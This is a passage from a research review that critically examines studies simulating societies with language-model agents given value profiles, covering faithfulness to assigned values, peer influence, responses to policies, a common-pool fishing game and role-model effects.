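The largest shift was among traditional personas balanced between survival and self-expression, many of whom the judge rated as survival-oriented. They account for 12.8% of all agents on GPT-4o and about 21% on the other two models. Some combinations that are rare in the survey sample, such as secular and survival-oriented, also became more common.

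The paper attributes this distortion to repeated interaction, but the drift it reports is too small to explain it. On GPT-4o, 12.8% of agents made this one move, while only 1.9% drifted under the strict criterion. Most of the distortion must already have been present in the first two conversations.

The topics may also have contributed, because discussions of drought, unemployment and retirement naturally turn to livelihoods, and the judge's definition of survival values includes economic security. Real respondents might also sound more survival-oriented on these topics than in their survey answers. Atif and colleagues compared the style and content of the simulated conversations with human ones, but they didn't have the judge infer real people's values from discussions of these topics, so it is unclear how many humans would count as faithful to their own profiles.

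### Agents without a biography

In a smaller test, the researchers removed all demographic details and left only the value profile. Strict faithfulness was 71% on GPT-4o, 68.3% on Gemini and 39% on Gemma. Details such as age, religion and job apparently make an agent follow its stated values less closely, perhaps because the model relies instead on what it associates with such people.

The comparison is imperfect because this test used only 82 personas, chosen to cover the combinations of values evenly, while the main sample followed the survey. People with balanced positions on both dimensions made up 19.8% of the main sample but probably about 12% of the smaller one. Running the same 82 personas with their biographies would have isolated the effect. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gains of 24 to 27 percentage points on GPT-4o and Gemini, since the margin of error with 82 personas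 is about 10 points. Gemma's gain of 7 points is within that margin. The paper also reports that drift rose slightly, but the strict figures correspond to only three, four and seven personas.

The smaller test also helps with a gap in the scoring rules, which explain only how to score personas assigned to one end of a dimension. Taken literally, the strict criterion rejects the label "balanced" and so would fail every moderate persona, which by itself could have made models look bad at playing moderates.

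The researchers apparently didn't apply it that way. The published shares fit a sample with ten personas for each of the nine combinations, except the one pairing secular and survival values, which has two. Fifty of the 82 personas would then be balanced on at least one dimension. If all fifty had failed automatically, faithfulness couldn't have exceeded 39%, yet GPT-4o reached 71%. Some moderates must have passed, so the shrinking middle is probably not just a product of the scoring. The scales may still exaggerate it, since the judge could reasonably rate somebody near the edge of the survey's "medium" band as "leaning".

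### How well the judge agreed with people

Two people rated 40 of the conversations. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. The judge's agreement was 0.67 with one rater and only 0.35 with the other. The alternative judge, GPT-5.2, did much worse, at 0.10.

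The task is hard because the judge has to infer an agent's worldview from fewer than 300 words about something like farm prices. That is all an agent writes in its first two conversations, since replies are 30 words and each conversation has about ten turns.

Errors by the judge could produce the paper's main finding. If every agent expressed its profile perfectly, but the judge misread half of the agents and made the same mistakes in both ratings, measured faithfulness would be 50% and drift would be zero, which is close to the published pattern. The judge's prompt could instead inflate measured faithfulness. It includes details about the participant, and if these contain the assigned profile, the judge may be more inclined to find it.

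Atif and colleagues therefore treat the percentages as approximate and rely on the contrast between low faithfulness and low drift. But a consistently mistaken judge would produce the same contrast. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because the same judge rated every condition. They show fairly convincingly that biographies interfere with value profiles on GPT-4o and Gemini.

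### Richer profiles

Positions on two dimensions describe a person in little detail. Three other projects used more of the survey to build their profiles, but most of their tests involved no interaction.

*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated 480 survey respondents from 12 countries. Fourteen "expert" agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised one part of a person's answers, such as those on religion or migration, and the summaries formed that person's profile. Agents given these profiles then filled in the same questionnaire and matched the real person's answers 90.78% of the time. The paper calls this restoration fidelity, but it mainly tests whether the summaries preserved the answers, because the profiles were built from the same questions.

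Predicting answers that aren't in the profile is much harder. When the researchers left out one area of values at a time and asked about it, accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for an earlier method that turns each answer into a separate statement. The metric is lenient, counting an answer as correct if it falls in the same general range as the real one. The gain over the earlier method varied from 13.7 percentage points in Britain to 0.1 in Egypt.

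Du, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *ValueSim*, set a similar task. A model turns 232 of a person's survey answers into a backstory. Three modules then answer a new question from cognitive, emotional and behavioural points of view, and a final step combines their answers. For 100 people, this method predicted the exact answer 50.4% of the time with DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), compared with 46.5% when the model was given only the three most relevant survey answers and 19.4% by chance. The gains were larger with weaker models.

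The backstories seem to matter less than the paper claims. Removing them slightly raised accuracy on DeepSeek-V3, from 51.1% to 51.9%, and on Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024), from 41.3% to 42.3%. Removing the three modules instead lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy to 45.6%. The backstories did help GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B, which are older or smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

A survey-based society can represent a population accurately even if it gets some individuals wrong. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested population-level accuracy for ten countries and territories, from Sweden to Ghana. They sampled respondents from each, put their answers to the questions behind the two survey dimensions into words, and had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 (early 2026), answer other survey questions as those people. For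 most combinations of model and place, the average of these answers was closer to the real national average than when models were given country labels or demographic descriptions. The improvement was largest for places that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana.

The simulated answers still varied much less than real ones. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities of the possible answers, increases the variety but also shifts the average. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction:

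$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for answer $k$, $r_k$ is the answer's position on the scale, $T$ is the temperature, and $\beta$ is the number that restores the original average. An invented example with three possible answers shows the effect, in rounded figures:

| | Disagree (1) | Neutral (2) | Agree (3) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
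| Model's prediction | 4% | 60% | 36% | 2.32 | 0.30 |
| Flattened with T = 2 | 13% | 49% | 38% | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| Flattened and corrected | 10% | 47% | 42% | 2.32 | 0.43 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to human answers to the other questions, which brought the spread of answers much closer to that of humans. But the method can't restore variety in conversation because it needs a fixed list of possible answers.

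Demographic details give a model a basis for guessing a person's values when the prompt doesn't state them. Once the prompt states the values, the details add little and may interfere, as they did in Atif and colleagues' conversations. In Wang and colleagues' tests, removing demographics lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 54.8% when the profile didn't cover the question, but only from 90.78% to 90.54% when it did.

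Only Wang and colleagues let the agents with richer profiles interact. Eight of them, a native and an immigrant from each of four countries, debated for 40 rounds with an agent that had no profile. Two model judges scored how well each agent's statements fitted its profile. The average score was 92 out of 100 in a debate about accepting newcomers and 84 in one called "Local or Universal". The earlier method averaged 81 and 75. The American and Russian natives stayed sceptical of newcomers throughout, while the agent without a profile was the most welcoming.

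These agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, as did agents in Atif and colleagues' society, where strict faithfulness was only 44.6%. The two figures measure different things. In the debate, the judges had the profile and assessed whether the statements fitted it. The profile covered the topic directly because the survey includes questions about migration. In the policy conversations, the judge had to infer the agent's values from remarks on other subjects. The debate scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83, but the reported significance level implies that only about 16 cases were compared.

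| Study | People simulated | What the researchers measured | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atif and colleagues | 1,238 | Values that a judge found in what agents said | Conversations in pairs |
| Du and colleagues | 100 | The same person's answers to other questions | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 480 | Answers to questions inside and outside the profile, and consistency in a debate | Debate among eight of the agents |
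| Abels and colleagues | Samples from ten places | Average and spread of each place's answers | None |

### How one agent's values spread through a group

A society that starts with the right mix of values may lose it if its members influence one another. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured this influence directly, using the same 56 specific Schwartz values as the ValueActionLens test. Its agents have no survey profiles, so any change is in the models' default values.

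For each value, agents answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities. A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorses the value. One agent first reads the answers of five others, some of which the researchers have prompted to take an extreme position. Its sensitivity is the slope $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the correction above) in

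$$y = \beta\bar{x} + c$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score of the answers it reads and $y$ is the score of its own. A slope of 0 means that it ignores the others, and a slope of 1 means that it moves as far as they do.

| Model | Average slope over 56 values | Change when the others' average falls from 8 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 0.61 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 0.56 | −2.8 |
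| GPT-3.5-Turbo (March 2023) | 0.45 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.41 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.32 | −1.6 |

The slopes also differ between values. On Qwen3-8B, benevolence and universalism together averaged 0.45, while the other three higher-order groups averaged between 0.61 and 0.62. Liu and colleagues conclude that prosocial values resist drift. But their method always pushes against the model's initial answer. For example, a model that initially favours equality faces agents that reject equality. The result therefore shows that it is hard to argue Qwen out of prosocial values, but not that a benevolent group would struggle to persuade a selfish agent to adopt them.

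Some of the change in the agent's score has nothing to do with values. The score varied by 1.9 points when the other agents sounded confident without promoting any value, compared with 6.1 when they promoted or rejected the value. The standard prompt also includes an instruction to examine the others' answers and give an updated one, which may encourage the agent to conform.

To see how far a change travels, the researchers altered one agent in a network and measured the effect on the agents at the end. This system susceptibility is the average change in the final agents' scores divided by the change in the altered agent's score. If one agent drops from 7 to 2 on a value and the final agents drop from 7 to 6, the result is 1/5, or 0.2. (The main formula divides by the change that the researchers intended, but the averages below use the change they achieved. Both rank the networks in the same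 order.)

| Network of Qwen3-8B agents | Average system susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Mesh | 0.21 |
| Chain | 0.16 |
| Star | 0.13 |
| Fully connected layers, two versions | 0.12 and 0.11 |
| Tree | 0.11 |

On average, a change in one agent had shrunk to between a tenth and a fifth of its original size by the time it reached the final agents. The effect was larger when the altered agent was central or could reach many others, and smaller when that agent read many unaltered answers, which diluted the change.

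The paper says that an agent's slope strongly predicts how far a change spreads. The evidence for this is thin. It consists mainly of three values traced through several rounds and a comparison across six values, in which the rank correlation was 0.54 to 0.60 and not statistically significant. The networks also pass messages only forwards.

A value assigned to one agent can carry through intact to work that other agents finish. In another test, one agent planned an essay, a second drafted it and a third revised it. The researchers told only the planner to hold a value, such as detachment from worldly concerns. The final essay still scored at least 6.9 out of 7 for that value, compared with 3 or 4 without the instruction. The later agents may have just followed the plan, so their own values may not have changed.

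The judge in this study is more trustworthy than the one in the survey-based society. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83 across 224 answers, probably because deciding whether a short answer leans towards yes or no is far easier than inferring a worldview from a discussion of farm prices.

Liu and colleagues' agents moved readily towards their peers, whereas few of Atif and colleagues' agents drifted. The two results are compatible because the setups differed. Atif and colleagues' agents met one partner at a time, and every prompt restated their profile and warned them that values change slowly. Liu and colleagues' agents had no profile and read five answers to the same question they were about to answer. Measuring the slope again in agents with survey profiles would show how much a profile reduces peer influence, and whether it does so at all when the agent never expressed that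 profile.

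## Changing the rules: incentives, punishment and a shared resource

Zhang and colleagues varied the values of CIVA's residents but kept its rules fixed. A limited search of recent preprints found no study that gives agents Schwartz profiles and then changes a tax, a quota, a health rule or a welfare payment.

*LLM Economist* (2025) compares tax schedules on 100 simulated workers running on Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024). The workers differ in skill, which the researchers set from US census data. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model designs the tax policy. Neither study seems to use Schwartz's values. Three other studies are closer to this report's topic because their agents have dispositions such as altruism or selfishness, and the researchers change the policy, the way agents agree on rules, or the example a leader sets.

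### Everyday helping under four policies

*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProSim, a simulation built to test how policies affect agents' willingness to help others. Each of its 104 agents has an age, education, income and job based on official Chinese statistics. Each also has scores for the Big Five personality traits and for four prosocial traits: empathic concern, moral identity, social responsibility and altruistic tendency. Each agent's prompt describes these scores in words and gives the social average beside each one.

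The four prosocial traits overlap with benevolence and universalism in Schwartz's model, but no score measures how much the agent cares about power, tradition or security, so this isn't a Schwartz profile. The program also seems to draw many of the characteristics separately, which produces some unlikely combinations. One sample profile in an earlier version of *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025) describes an unemployed woman with a monthly income of ¥50,220.

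The agents and 104 people recruited online read six everyday requests, such as a call for weekend volunteers or somebody asking to borrow a treasured camera, and rated their willingness on a seven-point scale.

| | Average willingness | Correlation with people over the six requests |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.23 | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 4.88 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.13 | 0.96 |
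| Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) | 4.11 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B (April 2024) | 3.76 | 0.85 |

According to the paper, every model's average was above the midpoint of the scale. But if the scale runs from 1 to 7, the averages for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B are below the midpoint of 4. The correlations also can't show which model resembles people most, because each is based on only six points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to almost 1 for GPT-4o and from −0.11 to 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.

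The researchers then added one of four policies to each request. For volunteering, the first policy required residents to take part, under threat of a notice or fine. The second paid them 100 yuan per session. The third was a message that many of the agent's friends had signed up and received praise for it online, and the fourth was a message praising volunteering as a civic virtue. Only the first policy is a norm, since the payment changes what volunteering is worth to the agent and the two messages try to persuade it.

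Enforcement raised willingness most consistently across models and requests. Payments were highly effective with people but had mixed effects on the models. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 became more willing on all six requests when offered payment, and by less than people did. Zhou, Wang and colleagues show the size of these changes only in a chart, so readers can't rank the four policies precisely for each model. But a city that used Llama-3-8B to choose between paying volunteers and fining those who stay at home could easily underestimate the effect of payment.

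Enforcement may raise the rating because the prompt tells the agent that it must help, and models tend to do what a prompt requires. The paper defines prosocial behaviour as voluntary, but an agent that volunteers to avoid a fine is complying with a rule, so a higher rating doesn't show that it has become more prosocial.

Without any policy, the agents' answers followed their profiles to some extent. The researchers measured each trait's contribution with SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, which Montes and Sierra used for norms. In both people and GPT-4o, altruistic tendency contributed most, and empathic concern also contributed strongly. In DeepSeek-V3, empathic concern contributed more than altruistic tendency. The paper doesn't report whether altruistic agents responded differently to the policies. A fine could mainly affect agents who would otherwise refuse, as in the background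 section's example of sharing food with a newcomer. Comparing how much willingness changed in agents with high and low altruistic tendency would test this without new simulations.

### Paying to punish somebody else's unfairness

In the second ProSim study, each agent judged 60 divisions of $30 between two players. The judge could accept a division and receive $10, or give up part of that $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. Suppose the first player keeps $20 and gives $10, and punishing costs $4. The first player, second player and judge end up with $20, $10 and $10 if the judge accepts, and $0, $10 and $6 if it punishes. The second player gains nothing from the punishment, so paying for it is presumably a way to uphold fairness or to hurt the player who was unfair.

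People punished less often when the division was fairer or when punishing cost more. The two GPT models came closest to this pattern, although they punished very unfair divisions even more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair divisions at a high rate almost regardless of the cost. Llama-3-8B also punished often but distinguished less between cases. Qwen2.5-7B rarely punished and responded to neither fairness nor cost.

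The rules set what an agent gives up to punish another. In a real institution, this might be the time it takes to report a neighbour. Someone using this simulation to decide whether to make reporting easier would expect more reports with GPT-4o agents, little change with DeepSeek-V3 agents, and few reports either way with Qwen2.5-7B agents.

According to the earlier version's appendix, the test's instructions also tell the agent that an equal split may be fair and that other splits aren't absolutely fair. The agent therefore doesn't need its own idea of fairness, and its sensitivity to unfair offers may partly come from this hint. The least fair offer in that version was $10 out of $30, so the study doesn't cover offers in which the first player keeps nearly everything.

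Zhou, Wang and colleagues don't report whether the judges' traits affected how often they punished. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), which compares agents with participants in a human experiment on punishment, suggests that profiles matter, since it reports that its agents needed personas in order not to punish. If punishing is the model's default, a society of agents without profiles will enforce its norms more readily than a human one, and a rule that depends on enforcement by neighbours will seem more effective than it would be among people.

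### An unequal policy and its spread

The third study tested unfair policies with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. In one case, an agent volunteered under the payment policy but received nothing, while another volunteer received the promised allowance. This reduced willingness by 25% to 32%. In the other case, everyone had to donate ¥1,000 regardless of income, which was 11% of monthly income for an agent earning ¥9,215 but about 1% for one earning ¥95,055. Willingness fell by 19% to 23%.

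The paper concludes that unfair recognition affects agents more than an unfair burden does. But the two cases also differ in the request (volunteering or donating) and the policy (a reward or a penalty), and either difference could explain the gap.

It is also unclear how much of each drop comes from inequality. An agent that doesn't receive promised pay might be less willing even if nobody else were paid, and a poor agent might object to donating ¥1,000 even if everyone were equally poor. Testing one version in which all volunteers go unpaid and another in which all donors have the same low income would separate these effects. The earlier version's prompt also tells the agent that the donation request ignores differences in financial ability, so part of the drop may come from describing the rule as unfair.

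To see whether the effect spreads, the researchers put 104 GPT-4o agents in a network where most ties are local and a few are long-distance. One fifth of the agents experienced the unequal donation rule. In each of 30 rounds, a random tenth of the ties became active, and the agents they connected learned about each other's behaviour. By round 10, most agents reported feeling more unfairly treated, including many whom the rule hadn't affected directly. Their willingness to help also fell. Zhou, Wang and colleagues call this the erosion of prosocial norms, although they measured only willingness to help and perceived unfairness.

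The paper says that agents learn of the unfairness through observation and inference. In the earlier version's appendix, they learn of it more directly: an affected agent's neighbour receives a message that close teammates, "after being unfairly treated by the organizers", have refused to donate again. If the neighbour's willingness then falls and its sense of unfairness rises, it joins the group that spreads the message. A drop in willingness from 6 to 5 on the seven-point scale would be enough, so an agent that is still quite willing to donate can cause its neighbours to receive a message about a refusal. The appendix mentions no way to leave the group, so it can only grow.

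The message can easily reach a majority under these rules. Each agent has about six ties. If the ties were random and every recipient passed the message on, more than half of the agents would have it after three rounds. The simulated spread was slower, so some agents probably resisted or the local ties slowed the message. Still, the result mostly shows that GPT-4o's willingness falls when it reads a message about unfairness and refusal. A comparison run with a message about generous teammates would show whether good examples spread as easily as bad ones.

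The paper also treats perceived unfairness as the mechanism behind the decline, because agents that rated their treatment as more unfair reported less willingness to help. But each agent gives both ratings in the same reply, and it may lower the second to be consistent with the first. The researchers ran the network only on GPT-4o, and they don't report whether altruistic agents resisted the message better than others.

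### A lake with a hidden payoff function

ProSim's agents rate what they would do and bear no consequences. In a common-pool resource game, several people draw on a stock that regrows, and they ruin it if they take too much. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten villagers who fish from one lake. The catch of villager $i$ is

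$$h_i = \alpha\, e_i R$$

where $e_i$ is its effort, from 0 to 1, $R$ is the number of fish, and $\alpha$ is the efficiency of fishing. If $R^+$ fish remain after the day's fishing, the lake then gains

$$r R^+\left(1 - \frac{R^+}{K}\right)$$

new ones. The appendix of the paper's 2025 version gives the capacity $K$ as 300. The lake regrows fastest when it is half full. With 150 fish left, it gains 45 in the rich setting ($r = 0.6$), or 4.5 per villager, but only 15 in the harsh one ($r = 0.2$). A full lake gains nothing, so villagers can fish too little as well as too much.

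In most earlier games of this kind, the prompt explains the payoff for each action. Gupta and colleagues leave out the payoff formulas, so their agents see only the state of the lake and everyone's past actions and gains. One reason is that people who share a real fishery seldom know exactly how today's catch affects next year's. The other is that a model may have seen standard games in training, so if the prompt gives the payoffs, it can repeat a familiar answer without working anything out.

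This makes recall harder but not impossible. Villagers fishing from a shared lake are a textbook example of the problem, and a model could recognise the story without the formula. The prompts also state some of the payoffs, including how much a villager must eat, that it dies if its balance becomes negative, and how much each side loses from a punishment.

Each round has four stages:

1. Every villager chooses its effort, fishes and eats.
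2. Every villager may name one other to punish, which reduces that villager's balance.
3. Every villager rewrites its personal strategy after seeing the efforts and balances of others. This is the social learning stage.
4. Every villager proposes a policy for the community, and all vote. The program puts the winning sentence into everyone's prompt for the next round.

The researchers first tested the design with hand-coded agents. In these, social learning means copying. Villager $i$ meets villager $k$ and adopts its strategy with probability

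$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta(P_k-P_i)}}$$

where $P$ is a villager's payoff and $\delta$ sets how strongly success attracts imitators. If the two have done equally well, the probability is 50%, and it rises as $k$ pulls ahead. Language-model villagers don't copy anything automatically. They read about the others' results and decide for themselves what to change.

The evidence that punishment protects the lake comes from the hand-coded agents. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the fish ran out faster. Stronger penalties generally helped at moderate growth rates, though not steadily. All the reported runs with language models include punishment, so its effect there can't be isolated. The 2025 appendix also lists the cost of punishing as zero, although the paper describes punishment as costly to the punisher. If the language-model runs used that setting, the agents didn't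 face the usual problem of wanting offenders punished but preferring that someone else bear the cost.

### Altruists, egoists and seven models

Each language-model villager began with a one-sentence strategy. Altruistic villagers drew theirs from a list of eight, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones from another eight, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". Villages were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. These strategies give a lot of guidance on how to fish, so they are closer to instructions than to values. Villagers could also rewrite their strategies every round, whereas CIVA's residents kept theirs.

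Gupta and colleagues ran each combination of model, village and lake ten times, for up to 50 rounds. They measured how long each village survived and analysed how much of the variation in survival came from each factor. The models were GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-32B (both April 2025), and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). The last row is calculated from the paper's published statistics.

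| Source of variation in survival time | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Share of altruists at the start | 2% | 2% |
| Combination of the two | 11% | 4% |
| Chance differences between runs | about 81% | about 65% |

In the rich lake, the choice of model explained about 11 times as much of the variation as the villagers' dispositions did. Villages on DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than those on every other model and often reached round 50, while villages on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds. Villages on smaller models often survived longer when the villagers started out selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes fished too little and starved. In the harsh lake, altruistic villages lasted longer on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, but villages on the smaller models collapsed early whatever the villagers' dispositions.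 A researcher who used only one of these models could therefore conclude that altruism helps a village survive, harms it or makes no difference.

Survival time is a strict measure, because a run ends when the first villager dies or when the fish run out. The listed penalty is 10 units, so a villager that has 6 units saved, catches 4 and eats 2 ends up at −2 and dies if punished. If punishment kills one persistent overfisher and saves the lake for the other nine, the program still records a collapse.

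### Voting against imitation

Gupta and colleagues also compared sets of rules by removing the vote, the information about other villagers' success, or both, in runs with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

| What the villagers had | Average survival, in rounds |
|---|---|
| Vote on a shared policy only | 27.1 |
| Vote and social learning | about 23.0 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

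(The figure for both together is implied by the overall average of 21.0, assuming that this covers all four versions equally, as the reported statistics suggest.)

The paper stresses that villages need some form of coordination, since those where agents could neither vote nor see who was doing well did worst. In the table, seeing who is doing well appears to add little by itself and may do harm when there is already a vote. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents in selfish villages imitate whoever is temporarily ahead, which would often be the one who has just overfished.

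How well the vote worked depended on the villagers' dispositions and the model. With only the vote, selfish villages survived for 38.2 rounds and the other villages for about 21.5. Villages running on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B averaged 32.3 rounds, and those on GPT-4o averaged 16.7. For GPT-4o, the paper reports that combining the vote with social learning worked better than the vote alone, so the ranking of the rules changed with the model. Selfish villagers may do well under a vote because they already fish enough to eat and need only a limit, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

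The policies that won the votes help to explain the models' results. In the examples from the rich lake, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending maximum effort. DeepSeek-R1 had cut this to 0.6 by round 10, and by round 50 its policy included penalties, contributions from richer villagers and support for two who were struggling. GPT-4o's limit was still 0.9 at round 10. It reached 0.6 only by round 30 and then stayed there. The paper describes GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, but this is true only of the later rounds. Because both villages had a limit on effort by round 10, a researcher who classified policies only by type could miss the difference between their limits.

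### Learning from a role model

In a third simulation, the Valley Tribe, Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) change the example that a prominent member sets. No formal rule forbids robbery, so any norm has to come from what agents see others do. *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* gives seven followers, all running on GPT-4o, the moral types from the hunter-gatherer simulation: universal, reciprocal, kin-focused and selfish. The paper refers to prosocial, individualistic and competitive motives, but its analysis counts the universal, reciprocal and kin-focused types as prosocial and compares them with the selfish type. Each follower can gather or share food, form alliances, exploit resources or rob others. Every evening it reads a report of the day's events and updates its beliefs.

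The main measure adds how much a follower values alliances and sharing, then subtracts how much it values exploitation and robbery. Each value runs from −1 to 1. A follower starts at 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.7, while the role model, Elder Yuri, starts at 3.6. Each condition had three runs of 30 days. The table shows the average over the last five days.

| What followers saw | Prosocial followers | Selfish followers |
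|---|---|---|
| Yuri cooperates and succeeds | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Yuri cooperates and fails | 0.73 | −0.60 |
| Yuri succeeds through gifts that nobody can copy | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Yuri succeeds, but followers don't reflect on it each evening | 0.68 | −0.06 |

Here the effect of the example clearly depended on the followers' disposition. Prosocial followers came to value cooperation in every condition, while selfish ones did so only when it seemed beneficial and they could copy it. In another experiment, the program turned Yuri into a robber on day 15. Selfish followers' scores fell below zero and mostly stayed there, while prosocial followers' scores fell but remained positive. However, apparently only two of the seven followers were selfish, so the results for selfish followers rest on few agents.

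The scores also overstate how much the selfish followers changed. By the end of the first condition, they said they valued cooperation about as highly as the prosocial followers did. Exploitation and robbery in the tribe had fallen by about 65%, but selfish followers still shared almost no food and exploited resources much more often than the others.

The convergence didn't hold across models either. When Yuri cooperated and succeeded, the two groups ended 0.02 points apart on GPT-4o, 0.58 on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 1.07 on MiniMax-M2.5 (2026). Liao and colleagues call their core findings consistent, which is true in that both groups' scores rose on every model. But the evidence that a good example is enough to win over selfish members is much weaker on the other two models than on GPT-4o.

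### Two dispositions or ten values

Simple dispositions make it practical to vary other conditions. Gupta and colleagues needed 420 runs to cover three mixes of altruists and egoists, two lakes and seven models, ten times each. Replacing the three mixes with ten villages, each devoted to one Schwartz value, would take 1,400 runs. If every value could be high or low, there would be 1,024 possible profiles before mixing agents with different profiles. Researchers can also check more easily whether an agent told to fish as much as possible does so than whether an agent expresses a profile of ten values. Atif and colleagues found that agents often failed to express a profile with only two dimensions.

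The simple scheme doesn't distinguish between motives that a rule may affect differently, and family is the clearest case. In the fishing village, a sentence telling the villager to catch only what its family needs counts as altruistic, while one telling it to put its family first and catch as much as possible counts as selfish. In the Valley Tribe, kin-focused agents count as prosocial, although their prompt lets them rob and even kill outsiders to help relatives. Schwartz's theory would describe such an agent as high in benevolence and low in universalism. That agent might support a rule that lets families pass on their fishing rights and oppose one that opens the lake to newcomers, whereas an agent that puts universalism first might do the reverse.

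The "altruistic" label also covers different motives. One of the eight altruistic sentences in the fishing village tells the villager to follow the community's guidelines strictly, which is conformity. If the village votes for maximum effort, as some villages did at the start, this villager should join the overfishing, while a villager that wants to preserve the lake for future generations should object. An average over altruistic villages does not show this disagreement.

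A fuller value profile could help predict which agents respond to each of ProSim's four policies. A fine should work best on agents that value conformity or security and may annoy those that value self-direction. A payment should appeal more to agents that value power, which in Schwartz's sense includes control over resources. Public praise should motivate agents that value achievement, and a moral appeal should motivate those that value benevolence or universalism. These predictions come from Schwartz's theory, and nobody seems to have tested them in a simulated society. Most of them can't be tested with ProSim's prosocial traits, which mainly describe how willing an agent is to help and give little indication of which kind of policy would persuade it.

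Such a test wouldn't need all ten values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompts worked better when they listed only the values relevant to the question, and the same approach could work for rules. For a fishing quota, four profiles, each stressing one of power, security, conformity and universalism, would cover the most obvious reasons to break or keep it. Running each profile with and without the quota gives eight conditions, or 80 runs per model at ten runs per condition. Gupta and colleagues used 180 runs to test the vote alone on three models.

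## What a simulation must show before it can assess a norm system

Suppose a researcher runs the fishing-quota experiment outlined at the end of the previous section, and the villages with a quota outlast those without one. That is a finding about simulated villages. A government that treats it as a reason to impose a quota on real fishers relies on five premises:

1. The agents act on the values in their profiles.
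2. The mix of profiles matches the population that the norm is meant for.
3. The environment contains whatever would make the norm succeed or fail in real life.
4. The outcome measure captures the value at stake.
5. The ranking of the norms stays the same when the researcher changes the model, the wording of the prompts or the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run).

The table shows how far the main studies tested each premise.

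| Study | Agents act on values | Mix of profiles | Environment | Outcome measure | Stable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra, tax society | No values assigned | No | No | One formula for each of two values | 500 runs per norm system |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIVA | Partly, with questionnaires and a model judge | No | Larger community, for one value | Several measures, which disagreed | Second model, three runs, but no norms compared |
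| Huang, Zhao and colleagues, constitutions | Survey answers not reported | No | No, rules never in force | Score not fully defined | No |
| Atif and colleagues, survey respondents | Yes, and fewer than half passed the strict test | Yes, and conversation distorted it | No norms | Judge checked against two people | Three models, but no norms compared |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues, ProSim | Partly, through stated willingness | Partly, with official statistics and 104 people | No | Stated willingness only | Five models, with different results |
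| Gupta and colleagues, fishing lake | Only by comparing whole villages | No | Two growth rates | Survival only | Three models, with different rankings |
| Rehm, fishery laws | No values assigned | No | Several levels of scarcity | Starvation only | Eight models, five runs each |

None of these studies tested all five premises. Atif and colleagues did the most to check their agents' values but had no norms to compare. Gupta and colleagues compared sets of rules but used invented villagers.

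### How unfaithful agents can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows why it matters whether agents act on their profiles. Of 100 agents, half have caring profiles and half have self-interested ones. Each agent that contributes adds 2 units to a common fund. One norm leaves contributing voluntary, while the other requires it and costs 60 units to enforce.

If every agent acts on its profile, voluntary giving raises 100 units, from the 50 caring agents. Enforced giving raises 200, or 140 after costs, so enforcement wins. But some self-interested agents may give without being forced:

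| Self-interested agents that give anyway | Voluntary giving | Enforced giving, after costs | Better norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 140 | Enforced |
| 10 | 120 | 140 | Enforced |
| 20 | 140 | 140 | Tie |
| 30 | 160 | 140 | Voluntary |

Everybody gives under the enforced norm whatever their profile, so the error affects only the voluntary total. If real self-interested people would keep their units, a government that trusted the simulation with 30 unfaithful agents would choose voluntary giving and collect 100 units instead of 140.

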